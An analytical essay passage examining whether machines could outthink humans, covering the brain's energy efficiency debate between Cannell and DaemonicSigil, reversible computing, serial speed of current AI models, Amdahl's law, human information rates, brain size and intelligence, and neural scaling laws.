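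One is reliability, because heat jostles everything in a computer and an energy barrier has to hold each bit in place. The chance that heat pushes the bit over a barrier of height *E* is about *e*<sup>-*E*/*kT*</sup>. The Landauer limit is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), and a barrier that low fails almost half the time. At 0.1 eV it fails one or two times in a hundred, and at 1 eV about once in 10<sup>17</sup>. Cannell therefore put the practical minimum between 0.1 eV for unreliable signals and 1 eV for reliable ones, or roughly 5 to 50 times the Landauer limit.

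Precision takes much more energy. A synapse represents continuously varying quantities by the number of ions that flow. A count of a few ions is very noisy, and averaging out the noise takes many more. Cannell calculated that multiplying to 8-bit precision, or about one part in 256, takes around 100,000 ions or electrons. At 0.1 eV each, that is 10,000 eV for each synaptic event, or 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. He noted that about 100,000 ions also cross the receiving membrane in a typical event.

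Cannell's final component is the energy needed for wiring. He treated a wire or axon as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which needs 0.1 to 1 eV to pass on a bit. The brain has around a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, and if they carry an average of 10 bits a second, this adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. Together the synapses and wires need at least 0.2 to 2 watts, while Cannell estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts.

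Of the three estimates, precision affects the result most. Each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many ions, and direct measurements that Cannell cites put the average synapse at around 5 bits rather than 8. A 5-bit synapse would need only about a sixty-fourth as much energy as an 8-bit one. Cannell replies that synapses vary widely and that the most precise ones account for most of the total energy. That may be true, but his result then depends on how many highly precise synapses there are.

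A smaller brain could save energy by having shorter wires. Cannell estimates that the brain is probably about ten times wider than its synapses and wires require, but that a brain a tenth as wide with the same power would be very hard to cool. Its surface would be a hundred times smaller, so each square centimetre would have to shed a hundred times as much heat.

### The case against Cannell's limits

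DaemonicSigil (2023) answered each of these arguments in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. DaemonicSigil accepted that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but pointed out that a computer can recover most of the barrier's energy and use it again instead of turning it into heat.

In a follow-up, *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, DaemonicSigil described how this could work. Suppose a particle sits in one of two wells separated by a wall, and its position stores a 0 or a 1. To erase the bit, the computer lowers the wall, slowly raises the floor of the "1" well, and then puts the wall back. The particle almost always wanders into the "0" well while the floor of the "1" well is still low, so the computer rarely has to lift it far. By DaemonicSigil's calculations, the chance of success can approach 100% while the average heat stays close to *kT* ln 2.

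Cannell objected that whatever moves the wall is also made of particles, which need barriers too. DaemonicSigil replied that the wall moves the same way every time, so moving it creates no new information to erase. Mike Frank, a specialist in low-energy computing whose work both had cited, later joined the discussion and explained that the 1 eV figure applies to conventional designs, which throw away the energy of each signal. More complicated methods can in theory get closer to *kT* ln 2, but they are generally slower, and most analyses ignore the energy needed to run the controls. This supports DaemonicSigil on the physics but leaves open whether anyone could build such a device.

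DaemonicSigil argued that nothing in physics requires a computer to multiply by counting ions. A digital computer can represent two 8-bit numbers with 16 bits, and erasing those takes only about 0.3 eV. That is tens of thousands of times less than Cannell's estimate, but it assumes that the computer erases no intermediate results, and an ordinary multiplying circuit erases many. Carlsmith's figures for an ideal 20-watt computer imply around 700 erasures per multiplication with today's circuit designs.

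The table shows how much the brain's apparent inefficiency depends on these choices. It compares each possible minimum with the brain's actual power use of 20 watts, assuming 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synaptic events a second and ignoring wiring.

| Least energy for one synaptic event | Energy | How far above it the brain is |
|---|---|---|
| One erasure at the Landauer limit | 0.02 eV | 7 to 70 million times |
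| Digital multiplication that erases only its inputs | 0.3 eV | 400,000 to 4 million times |
| Ordinary multiplying circuit, each erasure at the Landauer limit | 12 eV | 10,000 to 100,000 times |
| Ordinary multiplying circuit, 1 eV for each erasure | 700 eV | 180 to 1,800 times |
| Multiplication by counting ions, Cannell's estimate | 10,000 eV | 12 to 125 times |

Yudkowsky's figure of half a million fits the second row, and Cannell's claim fits the last. Even under Cannell's rule that each reliable erasure takes 1 eV, ordinary digital arithmetic could be at least a hundred times as efficient as the brain if engineers could make the wiring use little enough energy.

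Physics sets no minimum on the energy that wiring must use. DaemonicSigil gave the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy because moving a bit doesn't erase it. Cannell had already acknowledged that light and superconductors could carry signals with almost no loss, but considered both impractical for the short, dense wires inside a chip. DaemonicSigil answered that this is a judgement about engineering, and that calling it a thermodynamic limit makes it sound far more certain than it is.

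Cannell accepted part of this, agreeing that he should specify "limits for conventional computation", meaning computers that discard signal energy, as brains and all commercial chips do. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell (2023) also argued that Yudkowsky must have been discussing conventional computers, since a complaint about pumping ions would be irrelevant to a comparison with more exotic machines. That reading is uncertain because Yudkowsky called his benchmark "the thermodynamic limit", and his figure is reasonable by that standard.

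### A prize for checking the physics

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel found Cannell's analysis impressive but couldn't assess it, so he held a contest to try to settle the matter. His announcement, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), drew over a hundred technical comments. In July 2023 he gave $150 each to DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil and Steven Byrnes, with Cannell contributing to the prize money. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that he had judged as a layman and rewarded new and substantial arguments, without ruling on who was right.

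The contest still produced a good counterexample to Cannell's bound on wires. Erdil suggested checking the bound against a real cable, and a commenter called spxtr, whose field is nanoelectronics, did the calculation for a 100-metre coaxial cable. With an input of 1 watt at 5 gigahertz, more than 90% of the power turns into heat, but the remaining signal is so much stronger than the thermal noise that the cable could carry up to 160 billion bits a second. It would lose about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, while Cannell's lower bound was about 10. Cannell derived his bound from a model of wires in general, so one real wire that beats it by a factor of more than a hundred shows that the model is wrong, even though this cable is much too thick to go inside a chip and reading its signal also takes energy.

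Byrnes (2023), a physicist, explained in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* why the bound had looked right. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, although a wire can carry a clear signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chipmakers use the higher voltage for both because converting between the two is much harder. The energy lost in charging a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so using 700 times the necessary voltage loses about 500,000 times as much energy. This loss happens to be close to Cannell's supposed limit. Cannell had taken the match between his model and real chips as evidence for the model, but Byrnes's account predicts the same losses from standard electronics.

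Byrnes listed several ways to close the gap, including tiny devices that raise the voltage just before each transistor and mechanical switches that respond to much smaller voltages. He described a millionfold reduction as "very hard but not impossible" and didn't expect it soon.

By the end of the contest, Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, was "much more skeptical" of it and thought the tile model of wires was probably invalid. He still found much of Cannell's discussion of design trade-offs sensible. His assessment seems fair, because the contest undermined the claim that the brain is near a physical limit but did little to weaken the claim that it will be hard for conventional chips to do much better.

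Cannell's physics mostly concerns efficiency per operation, not per task, so even a brain that ran every synapse at the physical minimum could think inefficiently. A commenter on the award post pointed out that an operation at a synapse isn't a useful result in the way a finished multiplication is. Multiplying two long numbers by hand may take about 2,500 joules of brain energy, while an H100 chip uses less than a trillionth of a joule. The brain does much better at recognising a face, because its wiring suits the task.

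### Computers that hardly erase anything

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased almost nothing could use less energy per operation than the limit. Charles Bennett began working out how to do this in 1973, according to a history in *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*. This approach is called reversible computing, because every step preserves enough information to be run backwards.

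Ordinary circuits destroy information. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs a 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible alternative called the Toffoli gate passes both inputs through unchanged and flips a third bit if both are 1, so the inputs can always be worked out from the three outputs. A reversible computer can therefore carry out a long calculation, copy the answer and run the calculation backwards, which returns its working memory to its starting state without erasing it.

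The copy still has to be written to blank memory. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) show that a machine with a free supply of blank memory can appear to learn almost without producing heat, because the energy needed to blank the memory was used beforehand. If the machine has to reuse its memory, the Landauer limit applies again to whatever it erases. Riedel doesn't think this ruins the idea, since most interesting calculations produce far more intermediate results than inputs and answers. He also expects the extra steps to make large calculations at most two or three times slower.

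Reversible logic would save very little energy in present-day chips. Each operation releases thousands of times *kT* as heat, and only a tiny part of that is unavoidable under Landauer's principle. Engineers would first have to reduce simpler kinds of waste, for example by returning electric charge to the power supply instead of discarding it, as notes from the University of Cambridge describe. Frank says that reversible computing has overheads of its own and needs much more work before it is practical.

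Superconductors would instead reduce losses in the wires, because they carry current without resistance. Some work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, about 77 kelvin. The Landauer limit is also lower in the cold, but even a perfect refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the lower limit saves, so any overall gain would have to come from the wires. Byrnes rejects Cannell's physics but shares his forecast that neither superconducting nor optical links are likely to cut the wiring losses inside chips by orders of magnitude in practice.

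### How much chips could still improve

Cannell cared about the brain's efficiency because it affects how fast AI will progress. If the brain is six orders of magnitude from practical limits, he argued, chips could improve by about that much after machines match it. He thought this would take about two decades at the usual rate, or much less if AI sped up the research. If the brain is instead close to the limits, machines will match it only when chips have nearly stopped improving, and later progress will be slower.

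By Carlsmith's central estimate, a 700-watt chip does roughly as much computation as a 20-watt brain, which makes the brain about 35 times as efficient. Computation per watt has been rising by about 40% a year. At that rate, chips would match the brain's efficiency in about 11 years. Gaining six more orders of magnitude would take another 41 years, so even Yudkowsky's figure doesn't imply a sudden jump unless something greatly accelerates chip design.

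Cannell expected conventional chips to reach their efficiency limit sooner. He calculated that graphics chips made in 2021 used a few hundred electrons each time a transistor switched, which put them 10 to 100 times above the practical limit. He predicted that transistors might become another hundred times denser but less than ten times as energy-efficient. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a tenfold gain takes about seven years, so the trend should slow by about 2028 if he is right.

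However, his estimate assumes that future chips will do "all the same logic" as current ones. By Carlsmith's figures, an H100 uses about 350,000 times the Landauer limit for the erasures in its multiplications, and about 6,000 times the energy those erasures would take at 1 eV each. Much of the excess energy goes to moving data and controlling the chip. Better designs and number formats with fewer bits could reduce this energy use without more efficient transistors.

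Software can also improve without any change in hardware. In the discussion of DaemonicSigil's essay, several readers noted that an AI that rewrote its own code could get more done with each operation, however close its chips were to the limit. Cannell replied that he also considers the brain's software efficient, but called that argument "softer and less quantitative". The IEA reported a tenfold yearly fall in the energy needed for a given AI task, which is far too fast to come from chips alone.

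Efficiency may matter most because it affects who can run powerful AI. A discussion under the award post compared a superhuman AI that needs 1 kilowatt, about as much as a very powerful desktop computer, with one that needs 10 kilowatts, about as much as a rack in a data centre. Companies could easily afford either, but governments would find the 1-kilowatt AI much harder to control because individuals could run it at home.

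### Chips that imitate the brain

A chip needs 20 femtojoules to add two numbers, which by the lowest estimate is also enough energy for one synaptic event. But a synapse stores the number it uses, while a chip has to fetch its numbers from memory, which takes thousands of times as much energy as the entire synaptic event.

Cannell calculated that a model with as many connections as a brain would use almost 3 kilojoules to read all its connection strengths from memory three centimetres away. Doing so 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain keeps its connection strengths in place and sends only the neurons' signals, which are far fewer, over such distances. This cuts the traffic about 10,000-fold. Batching can only spread the chip's energy use over many users.

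*Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (Riaz, 2026) describes three methods that neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, chips use to save power. The chips put memory and processing close together, represent information so that most values are zero, and compute only when something changes. Event cameras, for example, have pixels that respond individually to changes in a scene, instead of recording a full picture dozens of times a second. They use a fraction of the power of an ordinary camera, and operators have used them to track objects and debris in space. The Australian company BrainChip sells a neuromorphic processor for cameras and sensors that must run on very little power.

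Neuromorphic chips achieve these savings on tasks that suit their design. In most scenes few pixels change at any moment, so a chip that ignores the rest saves a lot of energy. A large language model, by contrast, uses many of its parameters for every word, and graphics chips are very good at this dense arithmetic. Savings in sensing are therefore weak evidence of how much energy such chips would save on reasoning or conversation. Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside graphics chips in specialised jobs rather than replace them.

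Chips that multiply with continuous quantities, as synapses do, have the same precision problem. In 2022, the best designs that Cannell surveyed used about as little energy per operation as he estimated the brain does, but only at less than 4-bit precision. Their parts can't shrink much either, because a precise signal needs many electrons.

Cannell predicted that if brains are highly efficient, human-level AI will have to become brain-like. He counts deep learning as brain-like software, and its success fits the prediction. But large language models have so far run on conventional chips rather than brain-like hardware, and they use roughly as much energy per word as a person's brain if enough users share the chips. In 2023 Cannell didn't expect neuromorphic computing to be very viable until conventional chips had mostly stopped improving.

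### Birds and aeroplanes

A machine can be less efficient than the brain and still be more capable. A commenter called Vaniver made this point to Cannell by comparing birds with jets, according to another reader's comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. A bird may fly a mile on fewer calories than a jet, but the jet is much faster and carries hundreds of people. Nobody could have predicted the top speed of aircraft from the efficiency of birds.

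Another commenter applied this to AI by imagining a superintelligence with a brain the size of a factory. If energy is available, its designers can make up for poor efficiency by using more of it, which evolution couldn't do inside a skull. Even if machines were 1,000 times less efficient than brains, the New Carlisle site, which draws as much power as 52 million brains, could do the work of 52,000.

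Cannell answered that energy would become a larger share of the cost of AI as chips improved, but conceded that it wouldn't be a tight constraint on early human-level systems. He also said he didn't believe humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. He was arguing against a particular scenario of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI on ordinary hardware improves itself by many orders of magnitude within days or hours and then builds microscopic machines that kill everyone. The brain's efficiency matters somewhat to that scenario, because it affects how much better the hardware could quickly become. It matters much less to whether machines could eventually outthink people, since even Cannell, who argued hardest that brains are efficient, expects them to.

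The analogy has a weak point. Engineers can measure an aircraft's speed and passenger numbers, and they know that bigger engines help with both. A data centre can do more computation than a brain, but 52,000 brains' worth of computation may not produce a mind much better than a single brain's.

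## Whether machines could think faster

A machine that thought no better than a person could still outperform one by thinking faster, and computer components are faster than the brain's. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and axons carry signals at up to about 120 metres a second. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that computers are about a million times faster on both measures.

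These figures describe component speed, the rate at which the smallest parts work. Serial speed is how quickly a system finishes one line of thought in which each step depends on the one before, and it determines how long someone waits for an answer. Throughput is the total work a system finishes per second across all the lines of thought it runs at once. A thousand translators working on separate novels have a thousand times the throughput of one, but each novel takes just as long to translate.

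### A thousand switches for each spike

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people on hardware that already existed in 2025. In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they assume that the fastest neurons fire about 100 times a second. A transistor that switches a billion times a second switches ten million times in the interval between two such spikes. If a machine needs 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one spike, its advantage is:

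10<sup>9</sup> switches per second ÷ 100 spikes per second ÷ 1,000 switches per spike = 10,000

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a simple device that treats every neuron as either firing or silent. Some transistors record which neurons are firing, and fixed circuits compute which will fire next. This device would run at the speed of its transistors, but they doubt that it could do a brain's work, because real spikes rise and fade at different speeds and a device with fixed rules can't learn. They therefore allow hundreds of transistors for the state of each neuron, and suppose that 999 interactions alter a spike along its route, each affecting the next. They consider this very generous.

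The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **Neurons fire at most 100 times a second.** The maximum is closer to 500, which would reduce the advantage to 2,000.
- **Deciding whether to fire takes few extra steps.** The 1,000 switches cover only the effect of a spike, not the computation that triggers it. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that needed well over 1,000 switches in a row, but they know of no consensus among scientists.
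- **Every neuron has its own circuits, so all of them can update at once.** With 200 transistors each, 86 billion neurons would need 17 trillion, about as many as 200 H100 chips contain. The brain's 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses would need far more.
- **Signals arrive in time.** At 10,000 times normal speed, the 10 milliseconds between spikes shrink to one microsecond. A signal in a wire can travel about 150 metres in that time, so distance is no obstacle, but the machine would have to move 10,000 times as much data per second as a brain does.

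Yudkowsky and Soares use the figure to illustrate what is physically possible, and it is reasonable for that purpose. Even a hundredth of the speed advantage would let a machine do a century of thinking every year. The figure is much less useful for estimating what current chips can do, because they don't have separate circuits for every neuron and synapse.

### Why a thousand chips might run a thousand copies

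Cannell estimates that a graphics chip made in 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at a brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store the network's connections. About 1,000 chips could store them all, and together could do 1,000 times as much arithmetic as the network needs. Cannell argues that these chips would run about 1,000 copies of the network, each at roughly human pace, rather than one copy 1,000 times faster.

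Memory speed limits how fast a chip can run a neural network, because the chip has to fetch every connection strength from memory each time it uses the network. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading its full memory takes about 24 milliseconds. If a network is split across 1,000 H100s and fills their memories, it can take only about 40 steps a second, however fast the chips do arithmetic. Cannell estimates that a step in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds. Batching uses the chips' spare arithmetic capacity to run more copies of the network at once, which increases their total output but doesn't make any one copy faster.

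Cannell adds that brains already think in nearly the fewest steps possible, since recognising an object takes only a dozen to a hundred. Cannell concludes that no superintelligence on conventional hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain with the same hardware and clock speed.

An artificial brain might still think much faster than a human one. Cannell calculates that a machine that stored and processed information in the same place, as synapses do, would draw about 10 watts at the brain's top speed of 1,000 cycles a second, 10 kilowatts at 1,000 times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. A brain-sized machine drawing 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. Engineers couldn't solve this by spreading the parts out, because at that speed, a billion cycles a second, a signal travels only about 10 centimetres per cycle. At 1,000 times the brain's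 speed, however, a signal travels about 100 metres per cycle, which leaves plenty of room for cooling, and 10 kilowatts is very little power for a data centre. Cannell accepts that such minds could run at speeds "far beyond" a brain's. The memory argument is therefore an objection to fast thought on conventional chips, but nobody has yet built a machine that stores and processes information in the same place at close to the size of a brain.

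### Spreading one mind over more chips

Even conventional designs can reduce the problem by using more chips than they need to store the network. If a network that fits on 1,000 H100s were spread across 10,000, each chip would hold a tenth as much and could read its share in 2.4 milliseconds. The network could then take about 400 steps a second.

Chipmakers have taken this idea further by keeping the whole model in small, very fast memories on the processors. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX system links 256 chips that together hold 128 gigabytes. In an independent test, it ran Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, at 3,431 tokens a second. This is the speed for a single user, so the chips were working together on one answer instead of each running its own copy of the model.

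Splitting a model up this way adds delay, because the chips must combine their results before they can begin the next step. Each transfer between chips takes time to set up, however little data it carries. According to NVIDIA, communication can easily take as much time as dividing the calculation saves, or more. The LPX reduces the delay by planning every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle.

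A network with 10<sup>14</sup> connections, at one byte each, would fill 200,000 of these chips. Coordinating so many would be far harder than coordinating 256, so Cannell's objection is still serious for a network as large as a brain. The objection is much weaker if a machine can do the same thinking with fewer connections.

A commenter on Cannell's essay questioned whether machines need to think in as few steps as the brain does. A program that has to calculate a sine in two clock cycles needs a giant table of stored answers. With ten cycles it needs a much smaller table, and with 200 it needs none. A fast machine can therefore use extra steps in place of memory. Evolution would never have found a way of recognising images that took 1,000 steps in a row, because at 10 milliseconds a step an animal would wait ten seconds to see what was in front of it. The commenter imagined a mind that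 did most of its work in parallel but had a small, fast serial processor for tasks that need many steps in a row.

Cannell replied that serial speed is very hard to increase. A processor designed for serial work may have tens of billions of transistors but only a few dozen cores, and its clock runs little faster than that of a graphics chip with tens of thousands of cores. This is a good reason not to expect much higher clock speeds, but the commenter's idea requires only existing ones. Nobody knows how much of thinking would benefit from them.

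Customers can already pay for more serial speed. Anthropic's fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### The part of a task that can't speed up

Even without delays between chips, extra processors help only with work that can be divided. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest possible gain:

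speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Here *p* is the share of the task that processors can do in parallel, and *N* is the number of processors. Suppose a task takes one processor ten hours, and 90% of it is parallel. Ten processors finish the nine hours of parallel work in 54 minutes, but the rest still takes an hour, so the whole task is only 5.3 times faster. With 100 processors it is 9.2 times faster, and with 1,000 it is 9.9 times faster. The speed-up can never pass 10, because adding processors doesn't shorten the remaining hour.

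The same formula applies when one part of a task gets faster for any other reason, with *N* as the speed-up of that part. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs the language model GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than usual, on chips made by Cerebras. Er's *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (2026) reports a smaller gain on complete tasks. In Cerebras's own tests, the model finished a set of professional tasks called GDP-Val 5.6 times faster.

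If the model wrote 14 times faster throughout, writing took about 88% of the original time and the remaining 12% didn't speed up. Infinitely fast writing would then make the tasks only about 8.7 times faster. The true limit may be higher, since 14 is the maximum gain in writing speed and the average may have been lower.

### How fast current models write

Counting words is the simplest way to compare the serial speed of models and people. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports 103 tokens a second for Anthropic's strongest generally available model at its highest setting. Artificial Analysis reports 54 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table uses two tokens per word, which is somewhat high for English and so slightly understates the models' speeds. The typing and speech speeds come from Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), and the reading speed is the 240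 words a minute used earlier in the discussion of energy.

| Person or model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Compared with speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled typist | 4 | 120 | 0.75 times |
| Speaker giving a lesson | 5 | 160 | 1 |
| Reader | 8 | 240 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest setting | 54 | 1,620 | 10 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest setting | 103 | 3,090 | 19 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | 22,500 | 140 times |
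| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 103,000 | 640 times |

Models therefore write between 10 and 640 times faster than people speak. This is a large advantage but well short of 10,000 times, and the highest figure comes from a fairly small model.

The rest of the advantage is lost because each token takes so many clock cycles. A chip running at a billion cycles a second uses almost ten million cycles for each token from Claude Fable 5.2. A person takes about 190 milliseconds to say the equivalent of one token, long enough for a neuron to fire 19 times at the rate Yudkowsky and Soares assume. Current hardware thus takes about 500,000 cycles to do the work of one firing, while their estimate allows 1,000 transistor switches. The LPX takes about 16,000 cycles. Faster hardware has closed much of the gap without faster transistors, mostly by reducing the time chips spend waiting for data.

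Writing speed can also be a misleading guide to how soon a model finishes. At its highest setting, Claude Fable 5.2 takes 232 seconds to begin its answer and an average of 44 minutes to complete a task in Artificial Analysis's tests. Reasoning models spend the time before an answer writing out their working. In 232 seconds, Claude Fable 5.2 could write about 24,000 tokens, or as many words as a person could speak in 75 minutes. If a person could solve the same problem with a few minutes' thought, the model's faster writing wouldn't produce the answer any sooner.

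### Ten bits a second

People can think without speaking, so their thoughts might be much faster than their words. Zheng and Meister looked for evidence of this by measuring human behaviour in bits per second, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. They found a rate of about 10 bits per second across a wide range of tasks.

A skilled typist produces two words, or ten characters, a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they don't affect the task. By the same method, a person speaking 160 words a minute produces 13 bits a second.

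Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded to find out whether the limit was how fast people can move and speak. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the solver took in 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. The record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second. People seem to take in information about as slowly as they express it.

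The figure of 10 bits a second is only an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister's table includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Estimates for speech depend on what counts as information. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits a second for the sounds and 13 for the words. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the total would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious control of standing and walking, though he accepted the estimate for conscious tasks.

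Counting five bits per word, as for the typist, Claude Fable 5.2 writes about 260 bits a second and the LPX system about 8,600, which are 26 and 860 times the human rate. But this measure counts only the information in a person's decisions and leaves out the thinking needed to reach them. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces only five bits, after examining hundreds of positions. The low human rate shows that people take in information and express decisions slowly, though it is weaker evidence that all the thinking behind those decisions is slow.

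The eyes' light-sensitive cells can transmit over a billion bits a second, and a single neuron in the cortex can carry about 10, as much as the whole person. Despite this capacity, people seem able to follow only one line of deliberate thought at a time. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand parallel thoughts, each at 10 bits a second, would make the discrepancy smaller, and that the reason people can't have them is "a deep mystery". A data centre, by contrast, can run a thousand instances of a model on a thousand different problems at once.

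People probably can't catch up with machines by connecting their brains to computers. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that an implant with more electrodes can record more signals without helping its user make decisions faster. Typing through such an implant might eventually be about as fast as talking on the phone.

### Waiting for experiments and people

Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* quotes Zheng and Meister's suggestion that 10 bits a second is enough because our ancestors chose a niche "where the world is slow enough to make survival possible". A faster mind would often be limited by the pace of that same world.

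Suppose a biology project takes ten days, one for thinking and nine for growing cells. A mind 10,000 times faster than a person's would finish the thinking in under nine seconds, but the project would still take nine days. By Amdahl's law, the whole project would be only 1.11 times as fast.

While the cells grew, however, a fast mind would have as much time to think as a person has in about 250 years. It might design one experiment to answer several questions, or work out some of the answers by calculation, which could greatly reduce the number of experiments in a long research programme. The cells still wouldn't grow any faster, and the mind would have no new evidence until they had grown.

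Research on AI itself may involve less of this waiting. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning, and that Ultrafast mode is beginning to allow several rounds in one working day. This works if the experiments consist mainly of running the model. A faster model can't shorten the year that doctors must follow patients in some drug trials.

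Human review can also limit how fast the work gets done. OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast mode to investigate system failures, but they still decide what to change. The model can write 22,500 words in a minute, which would take an engineer more than an hour and a half to read. The company could save that time by letting the model act on its conclusions, but then nobody would check them first.

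## Whether more hardware produces more intelligence

A machine that thinks faster than people gains little from its speed on problems beyond its ability. Premise 3 therefore requires more computation to produce better thinking as well as faster thinking. Moravec believed that it would and McCarthy did not, and for decades neither had much evidence. Brains provide some evidence, but AI provides better evidence because engineers can change the amount of computation while keeping the design the same.

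### Brains with more neurons

Species with larger brains tend to be better at solving problems. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues gave 36 species two tests of self-control, one of which required an animal to reach around a transparent barrier for food instead of grabbing straight at it. Absolute brain size predicted a species' score better than brain size relative to body size. This favours premise 3, because it suggests that a big animal's extra brain tissue does more than run a big body.

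Neuron counts are harder to reconcile with the idea that more hardware produces more intelligence. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. About 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, and the elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in ours. The number of cortical neurons might therefore be a better guide to intelligence, but Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a person. Unless pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has shown, the number of cortical neurons isn't enough to explain differences in intelligence either.

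Brain size clearly helps intelligence, but so does the way a brain is built. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, yet Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the bird's counterpart of the cortex. A capuchin monkey has about as many in a brain nearly four times as heavy. Ravens also match apes on some tests of planning.

Among people, brain size seems to have only a small effect on intelligence. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence-test scores. Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.19 in a single group of about 13,600 people. Squaring these correlations shows that brain volume statistically accounts for only 4% to 6% of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is 10% larger than average would be expected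 to score about three or four points above the average of 100. Size may not cause all of that difference, since a healthy childhood could improve both brain growth and test scores. Men's brains are on average about 10% larger than women's, without a matching difference in average scores.

A weak correlation is still compatible with a large benefit from scale, because human brains vary so little in size. If every extra 10% of brain size added three IQ points, doubling a brain would add about 30, enough to take an average person into the top few per cent. Nobody has evidence that the relationship extends that far. Engineers can multiply a machine's hardware by a thousand, and we can predict very little about the result from studies of people whose brains differ by a tenth.

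### Equal power, unequal minds

An adult who struggles with fractions and one who proves new theorems both have brains that run on roughly 20 watts. In 1988, Richard Haier and colleagues scanned eight men during a test of abstract reasoning and found that those with higher scores used less glucose in the cortex. The sample was tiny, and later studies found that the pattern depends on how hard the task is, but none of this work suggests that exceptional intelligence comes from using more power.

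All human brains have the same general plan and the same kind of neurons, so the difference between an ordinary mathematician and a great one must come from fairly small differences in wiring, development and training. If small changes matter that much, engineers might find similar ones in software, copy them to every instance and also add hardware. This supports the view that machines could surpass us.

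A sceptic can use the same fact to argue that wattage isn't the limit on thought. If a struggling student's brain and a great mathematician's both run on 20 watts, a 200-watt machine may be no cleverer than a 20-watt one.

Both readings could be right. Design might be the bottleneck at 20 watts, and more power might help only once the design is good enough to use it. Each reading also has a weakness. Geneticists have linked test scores to a very large number of genetic variants with tiny effects, and some of those variants are probably slight faults. If so, the gap between ordinary and gifted people partly reflects those faults, and it's a poor guide to how far a mind could improve on the best human brains. The sceptic's view is untested in people, because no one has ever given a person another 20 watts of working brain, but AI researchers routinely run a very similar experiment on their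 systems.

### What ten times the computation buys

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next token in a piece of text. This error fell smoothly as the computation used for training increased, following a power law:

error = *k* × *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>

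Here *C* is the computation and *k* is a constant. Under a power law, multiplying the computation by a given factor always multiplies the error by the same fraction. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the error by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%.

| Computation | Error remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
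| 1 million times | 50% |

The New Carlisle site draws about 1.5 million times as much power as one H100 chip. If the law held over that whole range, moving a training run of fixed length from the chip to the site would roughly halve the error.

These returns diminish steeply, and the writer Kevin Kelly complained of something similar before anyone had measured them. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he argued that only the resources going into AI were growing exponentially, not its performance. When he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential progress, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. A power law predicts much the same pattern. It also counts against Wilks's view that a program's speed has little to do with its intelligence, because here the same kind of program reliably improves with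 more computation.

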